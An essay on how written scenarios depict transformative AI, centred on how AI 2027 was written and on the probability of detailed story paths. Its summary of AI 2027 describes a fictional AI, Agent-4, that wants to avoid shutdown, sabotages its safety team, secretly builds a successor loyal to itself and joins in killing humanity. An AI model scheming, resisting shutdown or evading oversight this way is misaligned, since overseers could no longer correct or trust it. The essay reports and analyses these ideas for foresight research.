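# How written scenarios represent transformative AI: comprehensibility and realism

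## What scenarios are and who writes them about AI

A scenario is a concrete account of a sequence of events by which the future might unfold. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and oil companies followed around 1970. Since 2021, scenarios have also become one of the main ways of thinking and arguing about rapid change driven by artificial intelligence (AI). AI scenarios must describe machines that do not exist yet, some of them cleverer than anyone who might write about them, in a form that a busy reader can follow and will take seriously. The main question about these scenarios is how much realism they must give up to do this.

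Foresight, also called futures studies, is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, and scenarios are its standard product. People in the field have argued for decades over what the word "scenario" means. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen definitions in *The current state of scenario development*. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions in *Defining scenario* and concluded that people complained of confusion mostly out of habit. They define a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, which belongs to a systematically prepared set of alternatives. Several well-known AI scenarios don't meet the last condition, because they tell a single story with at most a change of ending.

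Some scenarios describe only an end state, such as a day in the life of a future city. Others describe the chain of events leading to it, which Bishop and colleagues also call a future history. The main AI scenarios are of this second kind, and most of the argument about them is over whether one event would lead to the next. A path is one complete sequence of events, from the present to the end of the story. A scenario set is a group of scenarios designed as alternatives to one another.

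### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the probability of an event, or the expected value or date of something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Anyone who wrote a scenario to fit both dates would have to explain what people still do for a living in the 69 years between them, which survey respondents do not have to do.

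The theft of an advanced AI model by a foreign government illustrates the difference between a forecast and a scenario. A forecaster might put a 20 percent chance on some state stealing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a leading American model by the end of 2027. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, China's intelligence agencies believe they can steal the weights from the leading American company, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. China's leadership has to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, at the risk that security will be too tight by then.

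Anyone can check the forecast when 2027 is over, and a few hundred forecasts like it would reveal whether the forecaster's 20 percents come true about one time in five. The scenario has no such number attached. What it offers is a dilemma that a probability cannot express, and one that a head of security could do something about. Sarma and colleagues make this complaint on behalf of planners: a 20 percent chance tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular action would shift it. Defence planners, they point out, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. (Language models did most of the drafting of their study, for the research organisation RAND, while people directed the work and checked the facts.)

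Readers easily confuse the two. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's team added a note to *AI 2027* about its title. They explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across the board), and their median dates were somewhat later.

### Three purposes

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios into three types by the question their user wants answered. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?", and normative scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?" A plainer word for normative scenarios is prescriptive, because they show what their writers think should happen rather than what they expect. Teaching material from Aalto University explains that the writer also works in a different direction depending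 on the type. Predictive writers run trends and historical data forward. Exploratory writers also start from the present, but follow different driving forces and uncertainties to see where each leads. Prescriptive writers start from the desired end and work backwards.

Which objections to a scenario matter depends on its purpose. If governments will probably never do what a scenario describes, that is a serious fault in a prediction but much less of one in a plan. The damaging objection to a plan would be that governments could not carry it out even if they tried. A set of exploratory scenarios can succeed even if none of its stories comes true, provided that they prepared readers for what happened instead.

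Whether a prediction counts as a scenario is an old dispute. Börjeson and colleagues include predictions because so many practitioners use the word that way, though they admit that early scenario writers would not have done so. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967), one of those early writers, answered the charge that scenarios were divorced from reality by denying that they were predictive devices. Kokotajlo's team cannot use that defence, because they declare predictive accuracy to be their goal. A single work can also combine types of scenario. One ending of *AI 2027* came out of the team's attempt at prediction, and they added the other to show a more hopeful way for things to go from roughly the same premises.

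### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn worked at RAND in the early Cold War and later founded the Hudson Institute, another research organisation. He took the word "scenario" from Hollywood, which had taken it from the theatre. Spaniol and Rowland repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because he found the newer term "screenplay" not dignified enough, and that Kahn liked it because it emphasised creating a story more than forecasting. His book *On Thermonuclear War* contains a series of hypothetical wars, with assessments of casualties and, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, descriptions of how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

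Analysts used scenarios largely because nobody had fought such a war. Kahn thought of them as artificial case histories that could partly make up for the lack of real ones. He also valued them for forcing analysts into detail. In an abstract discussion, nobody works out the details because no particular set seems worth the effort, yet even a few arbitrary cases can teach a good deal. Some critics replied that only a paranoid mind could invent such plots. Kahn answered that planners have to take an interest in the many unpleasant ways things can go wrong. The defence of *AI 2027* is similar. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their task, like predicting a third world war, is impossible but still worth attempting.

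Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the method into business. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios, reports that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined a 1967 exercise at the Hudson Institute on the world up to 2000. At the time, Shell planned with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would be more of the same. Scenarios replaced that system. According to Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), his group presented top management in September 1972 with scenarios in which the oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose steeply. The scenarios dated the disruption to 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came with the oil embargo in the autumn of 1973.

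This became the founding success story of corporate scenario planning, but it is somewhat overstated. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. He concluded that he should aim to change how managers saw the world, rather than to produce a good document. *Ghost in a Shell* is more sceptical and treats the story of Shell's foresight as partly a myth of the management literature. Shell also circulated its first scenarios among British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Later scenarios projected a future in which the big oil companies still had a leading place. Persuasion was part of the method from early on, as it is in several of the AI scenarios.

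### The scenarios about AI

Three terms recur in these scenarios. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing AI research.

Kokotajlo's team measure this last effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. *AI 2027* also works through a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year with human researchers, it would halve every 3.65 days at this multiplier. That pace would be brief, because the diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have reached after five to ten years would arrive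 after about 18 to 37 days. A writer who assumes a multiplier this high has to fit years of research into a few weeks of story.

The first of the main AI scenarios is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year prediction that Kokotajlo published alone in August 2021. He had meant to continue it to human-level AI and beyond, but stopped at 2026. He returned to that task in *AI 2027*, written with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants to superintelligence, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-plays in which participants act for governments, companies or AIs). *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is exploratory. Its five scenarios range from a plateau in AI ability to an intelligence explosion, each with two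 endings, and policymakers can test their policies against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a story of an AI that escapes human control in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), to illustrate one way the catastrophe they warn of could happen. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo heads, is prescriptive, and Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

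Governments also write scenarios. The British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in 2026, following a set it developed in 2023. Academics write them too. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found 59 computing papers from the past decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those dated from 2022 or later. Many of the 59 used scenarios for purposes other than prediction, such as learning what the people affected by a technology want from it.

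Novelists and film-makers depicted AI's future long before scenario writers did. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, regards fiction as probably the most widely recognised source of ideas about that future, but gives three reasons to distrust it as a guide: its makers earn their living by entertaining, they are under pressure to give AI a body (usually a robot's), and hardly anyone holds them to account if the picture misleads. Scenario writers are easier to hold to account, at least when they commit to dates and numbers. But they also try to entertain to some extent. Alexander's job on *AI 2027*, for example, was to rewrite his co-authors' material in an engaging style.

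### Comprehensible, plausible, realistic

A scenario is comprehensible if its intended readers can follow its events and causes, and plausible if they find it believable. Both therefore depend on who is reading. A scenario is realistic if it resembles how events really go, whether or not readers believe it.

A mayoral election can show how they differ. Suppose a local newspaper asks three people, a month before the election, to describe how the vote will go. Anna writes that the mayor, two points ahead in the polls, does well in the last debate and wins by two points. Ben writes that a freak storm on polling day floods the road out of the district where most of the mayor's supporters live, so turnout there collapses and she loses by 200 votes. Carla writes 90 pages on the moods, lifts, babysitters and bus timetables that determine which of several thousand people get to the polls.

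Readers can follow Anna and Ben easily. Most will believe Anna and think Ben is showing off. But accidents do sometimes decide close elections, and Ben's story is realistic in a way that Anna's is not, because it includes an event nobody foresaw. His particular storm is very unlikely, but it is much more likely that some accident will matter. Carla's account may be the most realistic, but few readers will finish it.

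Kahn advised scenario writers to aim for plausibility, which meant among other things that characters should behave as analysts and policymakers expect people to behave. But he warned them not to limit themselves to plausible scenarios. "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible," he wrote, sometimes even in retrospect. At Shell, Wack always included a "surprise-free" scenario, although in his experience such futures rarely come to pass. He included it because managers who could not find their own outlook anywhere in the material would have rejected all of it.

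Plausibility has since become something like the official standard. Spaniol and Rowland note that intuitive logics, the most prominent school of scenario planning, which grew out of the work at Shell, treats it as the measure of rigour. This is probably partly because planners can ask an audience today whether a story is believable, but can't test its realism until the time it describes. Scenarios also need to be comprehensible, and good prose does not guarantee that. In the sequel to his article, Wack recalls hearing a well-known futurist present six scenarios. He called them beautifully written, if complex, and when pressed admitted that they were "impenetrable".

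Scenarios about superintelligence are harder to write than scenarios about oil were, because writers can't work out what a mind much cleverer than their own would do by imagining themselves in its position. Shell's planners could do this with the oil producers. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote of Iran's interest in pumping less and charging more.

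## How AI 2027 was written

About halfway through *AI 2027*, the AIs in the story become better thinkers than Kokotajlo and his co-authors, which made the rest difficult to write. They continued the story with dates and numbers. They have since talked quite openly about how they worked, so outsiders can tell roughly which parts came from calculation and which came from having to write something.

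In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AIs mainly to speed up its own AI research. Its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace by January 2027. In February China steals Agent-2's weights, which helps its leading company, DeepCent, stay about two months behind. From March, Agent-3 codes better than any human, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, with 300,000 copies running at once. Agent-4 has goals of its own, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, they vote 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4, governments hand more and more decisions to the AIs,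 and the American and Chinese systems make a deal at humanity's expense. In mid-2030 an AI they create together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to AIs whose reasoning people can read, takes over its American rivals' computing power with the president's help, and builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers.

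### Drafts, war games and comments

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Lifland described the work in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that when he wrote the draft, many people were talking about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. Much of that draft survived into the published version, though a lot changed, especially the quality of the writing.

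Kokotajlo's team started from the present day and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025. They then asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the whole scenario and started again. The website mentions one restart, while the introduction to the PDF edition mentions many. The team say they were not aiming for any particular ending. Working forwards means each event has to follow from the one before it, but a mistake in 2025 affects everything that comes later, which is presumably one reason to start over.

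When the writers got to 2027 in the scenario, asking what would happen next was no longer enough. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), that they would stop at this point, play several war games, and take ideas from the results. They considered turning one of the games into the scenario, but decided to write their own story instead.

Kokotajlo's favourite example of something the team learned from the games is the lie detector. In one game, players asked their very capable AIs to design a polygraph that actually works on humans. This made a treaty between America and China much easier to imagine, because each side could question the other's leaders about cheating every day. But the president in the game also used the device to test the loyalty of his own people. Many of them failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team had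 not been thinking about lie detectors before that game.

The games ended in different ways. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, most end with superintelligence, but in some the AI does what humans intend and in others it does not. Sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a third world war. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these games, so the single course of events it describes up to the vote is one selection from a wide range.

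The draft that became the published scenario dates from December 2024. At the end of that month the team sent it out for their largest round of comments, and more than 100 people responded. The reviewers they thank by name include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who later recommended the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the current approach to AI. Congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks advised the team on politics, where they had no model to rely on. Kokotajlo admits that nobody knew what would happen. JD Vance wins the 2028 presidential election in the story, but Kokotajlo told Sun that this was only a best guess and that readers shouldn't make much of it.

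While the team were writing, real events kept overtaking the early chapters. They worried at first about having to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, then realised that it would be over before they published. As Kokotajlo remembers it, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law in an earlier draft. When the bill failed, they changed the story to one with no meaningful regulation.

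Scott Alexander joined the project last. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), he writes that he had volunteered part-time since October, and he disclaims any credit for the forecast itself. He rewrote several drafts from start to finish. Lifland thinks this contributed greatly to the scenario's success, although Alexander spent much less time on the project than anyone else. Kokotajlo thinks this division of labour also separates *AI 2027* from fiction, because the researchers decided what happens by asking what was likely, and a skilled writer made it entertaining only afterwards. That defence seems reasonable for the main events, but it less clearly covers every small detail, since much of what makes a draft more engaging is detail.

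### Which numbers shaped the story

On the AI 2027 website, a panel beside the story gives figures for each period, and longer supplements forecast computing power, security, the AIs' goals, the date at which AI can automate coding, and the speed of progress after that. Lifland says the team did the calculations first and wrote the story to match in only some of these cases.

Dean's forecasts of computing power were mostly finished early, and the team copied the results into the scenario and could easily adjust them later. In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and OpenBrain has 20 percent in August 2027. Changing either figure by a percentage point or two would hardly affect the plot.

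The team set the story in 2027 because that was roughly Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo reasoned that AIs were already very good at most things except long projects, where they have to notice their own mistakes and change course. He thought companies had not yet put much training into this skill, so a few more rounds of scaling might be enough. He also couldn't name a benchmark that AIs would not have mastered by 2026 or 2027.

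The formal model, which came later, relies mainly on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. According to the scenario, METR found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In the original model, Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the rate of doubling would stay steady, 45 percent that it would accelerate and 10 percent that it would slow.

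A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the next doubling takes *T* months, and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *r*).

If *T* is four months and *r* is 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, which means that no coding task is too long for the AI. If *r* is 0.99, the same thing takes 400 months, or more than 33 years. (Lifland's team count in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, rather than in months, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

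Lifland says he set the rate of acceleration largely by intuition, though he also gave some weight to past data. He reasons that someone who can already manage a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many. Forecasters also disagree widely about how long the time horizon must be before AI can fully replace human coders. A model like this can show that 2027 is a defensible date, but it can't single it out. AI Futures Project similarly describes the supplement as a justification for thinking the date plausible.

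The speed forecast influenced the plot somewhat more, helping the team space out four milestones in the race ending: an AI that can do the work of the best human coder in March 2027, one that can do all AI research in August, one that vastly exceeds the best human researcher in November, and full superintelligence in December. Beyond that, the forecasts of dates and speed served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. By the time the supplements were ready, moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making progress twice as fast or twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting.

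Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 before publication. Alexander writes that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still the single most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". In July 2025 the team revised the forecast again, moving its median back by a year and a half, but left the story in 2027.

A shift of one year probably makes little difference, but a longer one would. Lifland argues that if AI automates coding very soon, this suggests that each improvement in ability takes relatively little computing power and research, so the remaining steps to superintelligence will probably be quick as well. If automating coding takes until 2035, the later steps will probably be slower too. A version of *AI 2027* set in the 2030s would therefore need changes to its plot as well as its dates. For example, the committee would have more time to find out what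 was wrong with Agent-4, and might not have to vote in a panic.

### Choosing what the AIs want

A story has to give one answer to a question, even where a forecast could spread probability over several. The clearest case in *AI 2027* is what the AIs want. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sorts the possibilities into six groups. An AI might follow the written rules its company gives it, what the developers meant by those rules, or a distorted version of either. It might want the reward it gets in training, or it might pursue goals that were only correlated with reward during training. The last group covers everything else, including ideas about how AIs behave that the AI absorbed from science fiction.

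An experiment with a tiny neural network illustrates the fifth group. Researchers trained the network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it and headed for the corner. Some goals of this kind, called instrumentally convergent goals, are useful in almost any task, such as gaining knowledge, resources or power. An AI could first pursue them as a means to finish its work and later pursue them for their own sake.

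Lifland recalls that the team did not know which goals to give Agent-4. They wrote out the hypotheses, which became the supplement, and put the one that seemed most likely into the story. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. Speaking from memory, Lifland put the probability of that specific choice at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

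The supplement gives higher figures for the broader question of whether goals from the fifth group would feature prominently in Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland put the probability at 50, 80 and 50 percent respectively. An AI can have several prominent goals at once, so the percentages for the different groups add up to more than 100. The three also disagreed sharply, with Kokotajlo putting 50 percent on reward as a prominent goal and Larsen only 5.

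The choice of Agent-4's goals also affects the plot. In the race ending, laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth, and bioengineered creatures resembling humans sit in offices approving of the results, because an AI with Agent-4's goals would like that. The choice may also affect the committee's vote. Kokotajlo points out that a competent safety team should be able to catch an AI that cared mainly about reward by secretly offering it a large reward for doing something plainly forbidden. The committee might then have had much better evidence.

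Lifland defends the choice of goal by arguing that any specific goal would have been unlikely. If the team had written only that Agent-4's goal differed from what its makers intended, they would more probably have been right, but critics would have had less to argue with and the team less to reason from. This is a good reason to choose a specific goal. Readers still need to know that it was a choice, and the team say so in a box that accompanies the story.

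The AI 2027 team also had to settle the open question of whether AIs would keep reasoning in written text. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain lets its AIs think in long strings of numbers instead. These could carry more than 1,000 times as much information from one step of reasoning to the next, but people can't read them. As far as the team knew in April 2025, no leading company had done this in its best models, and they guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. The team writes that if AIs still reason in mostly honest English when they automate AI research, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic", since their makers would notice bad intentions more easily. The slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain returning to reasoning that people can read.

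### Why there are two endings

The team first wrote the race ending as their prediction, then went back to the committee's vote and wrote a second ending that shows what they considered the most likely way for humans to stay in control. Lifland gives several reasons for adding it. The team wanted to show which decisions separate success from failure, and they thought a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also hoped two endings would appeal to a wider audience.

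The AI 2027 team found a good ending surprisingly hard to write. In the published version, OpenBrain slows down in October 2027 and is lucky enough to have an AI that shares its makers' goals within a few months, by January 2028. For a while the team tried to write an ending that would still go well if this work took much longer, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic to them. OpenBrain's lead over China leaves room for a short pause, but a long one needed assumptions about geopolitics that the team did not believe.

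The ending they settled on depends on other lucky developments too. The heads of rival companies agree to let the government absorb their projects, accept token payments for their computing power and do not sue. China is just as worried about its own AI but chooses a safety method that fails, so when the two countries negotiate the final deal, America's AI is obedient and China's is treacherous. OpenBrain's own method works, although its staff have too little time to test it to be sure.

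The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* is blunter. It calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo's team would probably dispute the first claim more than the second. They consider both endings plausible, but Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it could reasonably expect.

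The failed attempt at a story showed the team which of their own beliefs kept them from writing it, which a list of probabilities might not have done. It is not direct evidence about what governments would do, because writers with other views of China or Congress might have made the story work. The team also insisted that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation. Their recommendation came later, in *AI 2040*. Because that scenario is prescriptive, they could assume the cooperation that they were unwilling to predict.

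### Where the authors become less sure

AI 2027 marks two points after which readers should trust the story less. The first is the end of 2026. Until then, Kokotajlo's team mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so progress no longer follows those trends and small errors compound. The team calls the pace of progress during 2027 roughly its median guess, but considers it plausible that progress could be about five times faster or slower. The second point is just before the committee votes in October 2027. From there on, the team is guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

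AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last moment in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction, so its war games begin there. The team thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, but might do almost anything afterward.

AI 2027 covers several months in each chapter about 2025 and 2026, then has a new chapter every month from January 2027. The shorter intervals suit the plot, because a year of algorithmic progress now happens in weeks, but they also give the most precise dates to the events that the writers were least able to predict. Readers can easily miss the warnings about this uncertainty, because the website keeps them in expandable boxes and the PDF edition moves them to appendices.

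### Other scenarios that follow a single path

*What 2026 Looks Like* took much less work than *AI 2027*. It grew out of an online workshop at AI Impacts, a research group where Kokotajlo worked at the time. The organisers started a timer and everyone wrote a story about the future. Many participants imagined a day in someone's life, while Kokotajlo and a few others wrote timelines. He then expanded his, which he guesses took two months of half-time work. He estimates that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

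Even the smaller project gave him ideas he says he wouldn't otherwise have had. Going year by year, he had to ask what chatbots would say about their feelings once millions of people were asking. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give dull official answers, and that users would then demand more personality.

The sequel was delayed because, according to Alexander, Kokotajlo was limited in what he could say publicly after he joined OpenAI. He wrote an unpublished scenario there, and while writing it he noticed that companies that fall behind in the race have a motive to start calling for safety rules. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors do this in July 2027.

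*What 2026 Looks Like* covers the kind of period in which extending trends works fairly well, and Kokotajlo did not have to imagine an AI that could outthink him for it. Even if its predictions proved excellent, they would be little evidence that the chapters of *AI 2027* from 2027 onwards are accurate.

Alexander names two other predecessors, L Rudolf L and Joshua Clymer, and claims that *AI 2027* is more detailed and better supported by evidence than their work. Clymer's story is about how AI might take over in two years. A writer with that subject starts from the ending and looks for a believable route to it. Kokotajlo's team wrote their slowdown ending this way, but not their race ending. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future* is, as its title suggests, closer to a chronicle. When AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for alternative scenarios, it listed both stories as examples of the quality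 it wanted. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people had entered and that most of their work was weak.

His organisation has since written further alternatives itself. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption that one company dominates the American race, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind at the start of 2027. With a lead that short, OpenBrain could lose first place among American companies during the slowdown ending's few months of delay, even without competition from China.

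## How a writer picks one path, and how likely that path is

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. Suppose a writer puts twenty events into a story, and thinks each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Each event is a good bet, but the chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 percent. This follows from the conjunction rule: the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. No probability is greater than 1, so an extra event can never make a story more likely, and it usually makes it less so. Even if each event is 95 percent likely, a story with twenty of them has only about a 36 percent chance. People are bad at judging this by feel, and *AI 2027* has far more than twenty events.

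Lifland said in an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan that his team tried to make the story as plausible as they could at the level of detail they had chosen. Kokotajlo set a similar standard in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), where he wrote that he knew of no similarly detailed story that he found clearly more plausible. This seems the right comparison, because any story that detailed has a tiny probability.

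A story that is wrong somewhere can still be right in most places. If the twenty events were independent, the writer could expect to get 16 right and would have about a 91 percent chance of getting at least 14 right. But events in a real story depend on one another, so an early mistake may make many of the later ones wrong too.

The ending of a scenario is more likely than the exact story that leads to it. If China stole Agent-2's weights in May 2027 instead of February, or caught up without stealing anything, the story in *AI 2027* would be false, but the race between the two countries might go much the same way. The probability of an ending is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps along a single route can get as low a number as they like by dividing the route into more steps.

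Unlikely scenarios can be useful in the way fire drills are. Suppose a hotel rehearses for a fire that starts in the laundry at two in the morning. That exact fire will probably never happen, but the drill shows that the night porter has no key to the back stairs, which would matter in most fires.

Forecasters can also use an unlikely story to find out what would change their minds. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024) describes a workshop where each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then discussed the scenarios, including when they would expect superintelligence if someone else's scenario had come true up to a certain stage. Participants could answer this even about a scenario they thought very unlikely, and two people who agreed on a date might discover that they would react quite differently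 to the same events.

### Choosing the likeliest event at every step

If every detailed path is improbable, a writer's obvious choice is the least improbable one. The writer might try to find it by asking what is most likely to happen next, writing that down, then assuming it has happened and asking again. This produces the stepwise most likely path. Kokotajlo's year-by-year method in 2021 was close to this, and he told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that the method for *AI 2027* was very similar.

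Lifland explained to Filan what goes wrong if a writer applies the rule strictly. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month that something really crazy happens. Since it probably won't happen in any given month, the writer leaves it out every month, and after five years the story contains no crazy events. But over those 60 months the writer should expect 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 of them. If the months are independent, the chance of none is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 percent. The story therefore has about an 84 percent chance of being wrong to leave them all out, even though the writer chose the more likely outcome each month.

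The story without surprises is still the most likely single path. It is about 32 times as likely as the path whose only surprise comes in, say, March of the second year. But there are 60 paths with exactly one surprise, one for each month, and together they have a probability of about 30 percent. Paths with exactly two surprises add another 27 percent.

Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, has a standard example of this. *The Source Coding Theorem* (MacKay, 2003) considers strings of 100 ones and zeros in which each digit independently has a 10 percent chance of being a one. The most probable string is all zeros, but a string usually contains about 10 ones, give or take 3. The fifteen random samples that MacKay prints contain between 7 and 16.

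Any particular sequence with ten heads is about 3.5 billion times less likely than 100 tails. However, there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a 13 percent chance of occurring, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for 100 tails.

Information theorists measure a sequence's surprise in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its probability. They call a sequence typical if its surprise is close to the average, which here is 46.9 bits. As the number of tosses grows, the sequence becomes almost certain to be typical. The sequence of 100 tails has only 15.2 bits of surprise, so it is too probable to be typical.

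By analogy, a typical path has about as many surprises as the writer's own probabilities imply. The stepwise path is less typical the more chances there are for something strange to happen. If one kind of surprise has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the chance of five years without one is about 16 percent. If there are three independent kinds, each with that same monthly chance, such as a war, a political scandal and a scientific breakthrough, the writer should expect 5.4 surprises over the five years, and the chance of none falls to 0.4 percent.

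Real surprises aren't independent. A war over Taiwan, for example, would make a shortage of computer chips much more likely. If surprises cluster, quiet stretches are more common than these figures suggest, and troubled stretches are worse. Clustering doesn't fix the rule, because the stepwise path still leaves out any surprise that never becomes more likely than not.

Choosing the most likely event at each step doesn't guarantee the most likely complete path. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Congress will pass no AI law next year. Without a law, the company most likely to lead a year later has only a 40 percent chance of doing so. With a law, today's leader has a 90 percent chance of staying ahead. The rule selects the path with no law, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent. The path in which Congress passes a law and today's leader stays ahead has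 a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent.

Some writers have deliberately left out surprises. In the 1970s, the Hudson Institute's *Hudson Standard World #1* offered companies a "surprise-free, largely business-as-usual projection" of the rest of the century, as the first of ten alternatives. The Institute advised readers not to treat it as a prediction. Kokotajlo's team aimed for predictive accuracy, so a shortage of surprises matters more for them.

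Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few crazy events, though the team tried somewhat to avoid this, and that they perhaps should have included more. Max Harms makes the same criticism in his commentary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calling the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He suggests events that might disrupt it, including huge tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. But he also understands why the team left such events out. Adding a few would make the story's level of strangeness more realistic, but it would also make the details less realistic, because those particular events probably won't happen.

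### How finely to divide events

A writer who chooses the most likely event still has to decide what counts as one event. Suppose the writer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an advanced AI will want what its makers intended and a 60 percent chance that it will want something else. "Something else" is the most likely outcome if the writer treats it as one option. But if the writer divides it into six specific goals, each with a 10 percent chance, the most likely outcome is that the AI wants what its makers intended. The writer's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the first story may end in disaster and the second probably won't.

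Dividing time into shorter steps has the same effect. A writer may expect no major surprise next month but still be 84 percent confident that there will be at least one in the next five years. A story written month by month therefore tends to be calmer than one written in five-year blocks, even if the same person writes both.

Asking month by month would also have kept most inventions out of *AI 2027*. A writer who asked each month whether OpenBrain's AIs would learn to think in strings of numbers might have answered no every time. But if AI research speeds up enormously, someone would very likely discover something important. So it makes more sense to decide first that there will be some breakthroughs and then choose the most believable candidates.

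A scenario writer can decide which features of the future matter, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date or whether humans stay in control, and choose the most likely outcome for those. Physicists do something similar with a box of gas. They describe its temperature and pressure, which are much the same across a vast number of molecular arrangements, rather than the exact position of every molecule. There is no neutral way to decide which features matter, so two writers with identical beliefs could reasonably produce different stories.

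### What "2027" meant

Most of the public argument about the likelihood of *AI 2027* has been about its date. A forecast of a date usually spreads probability over many years. A writer can pick a single year from it, such as the mode (the most likely year) or the median (the year by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened).

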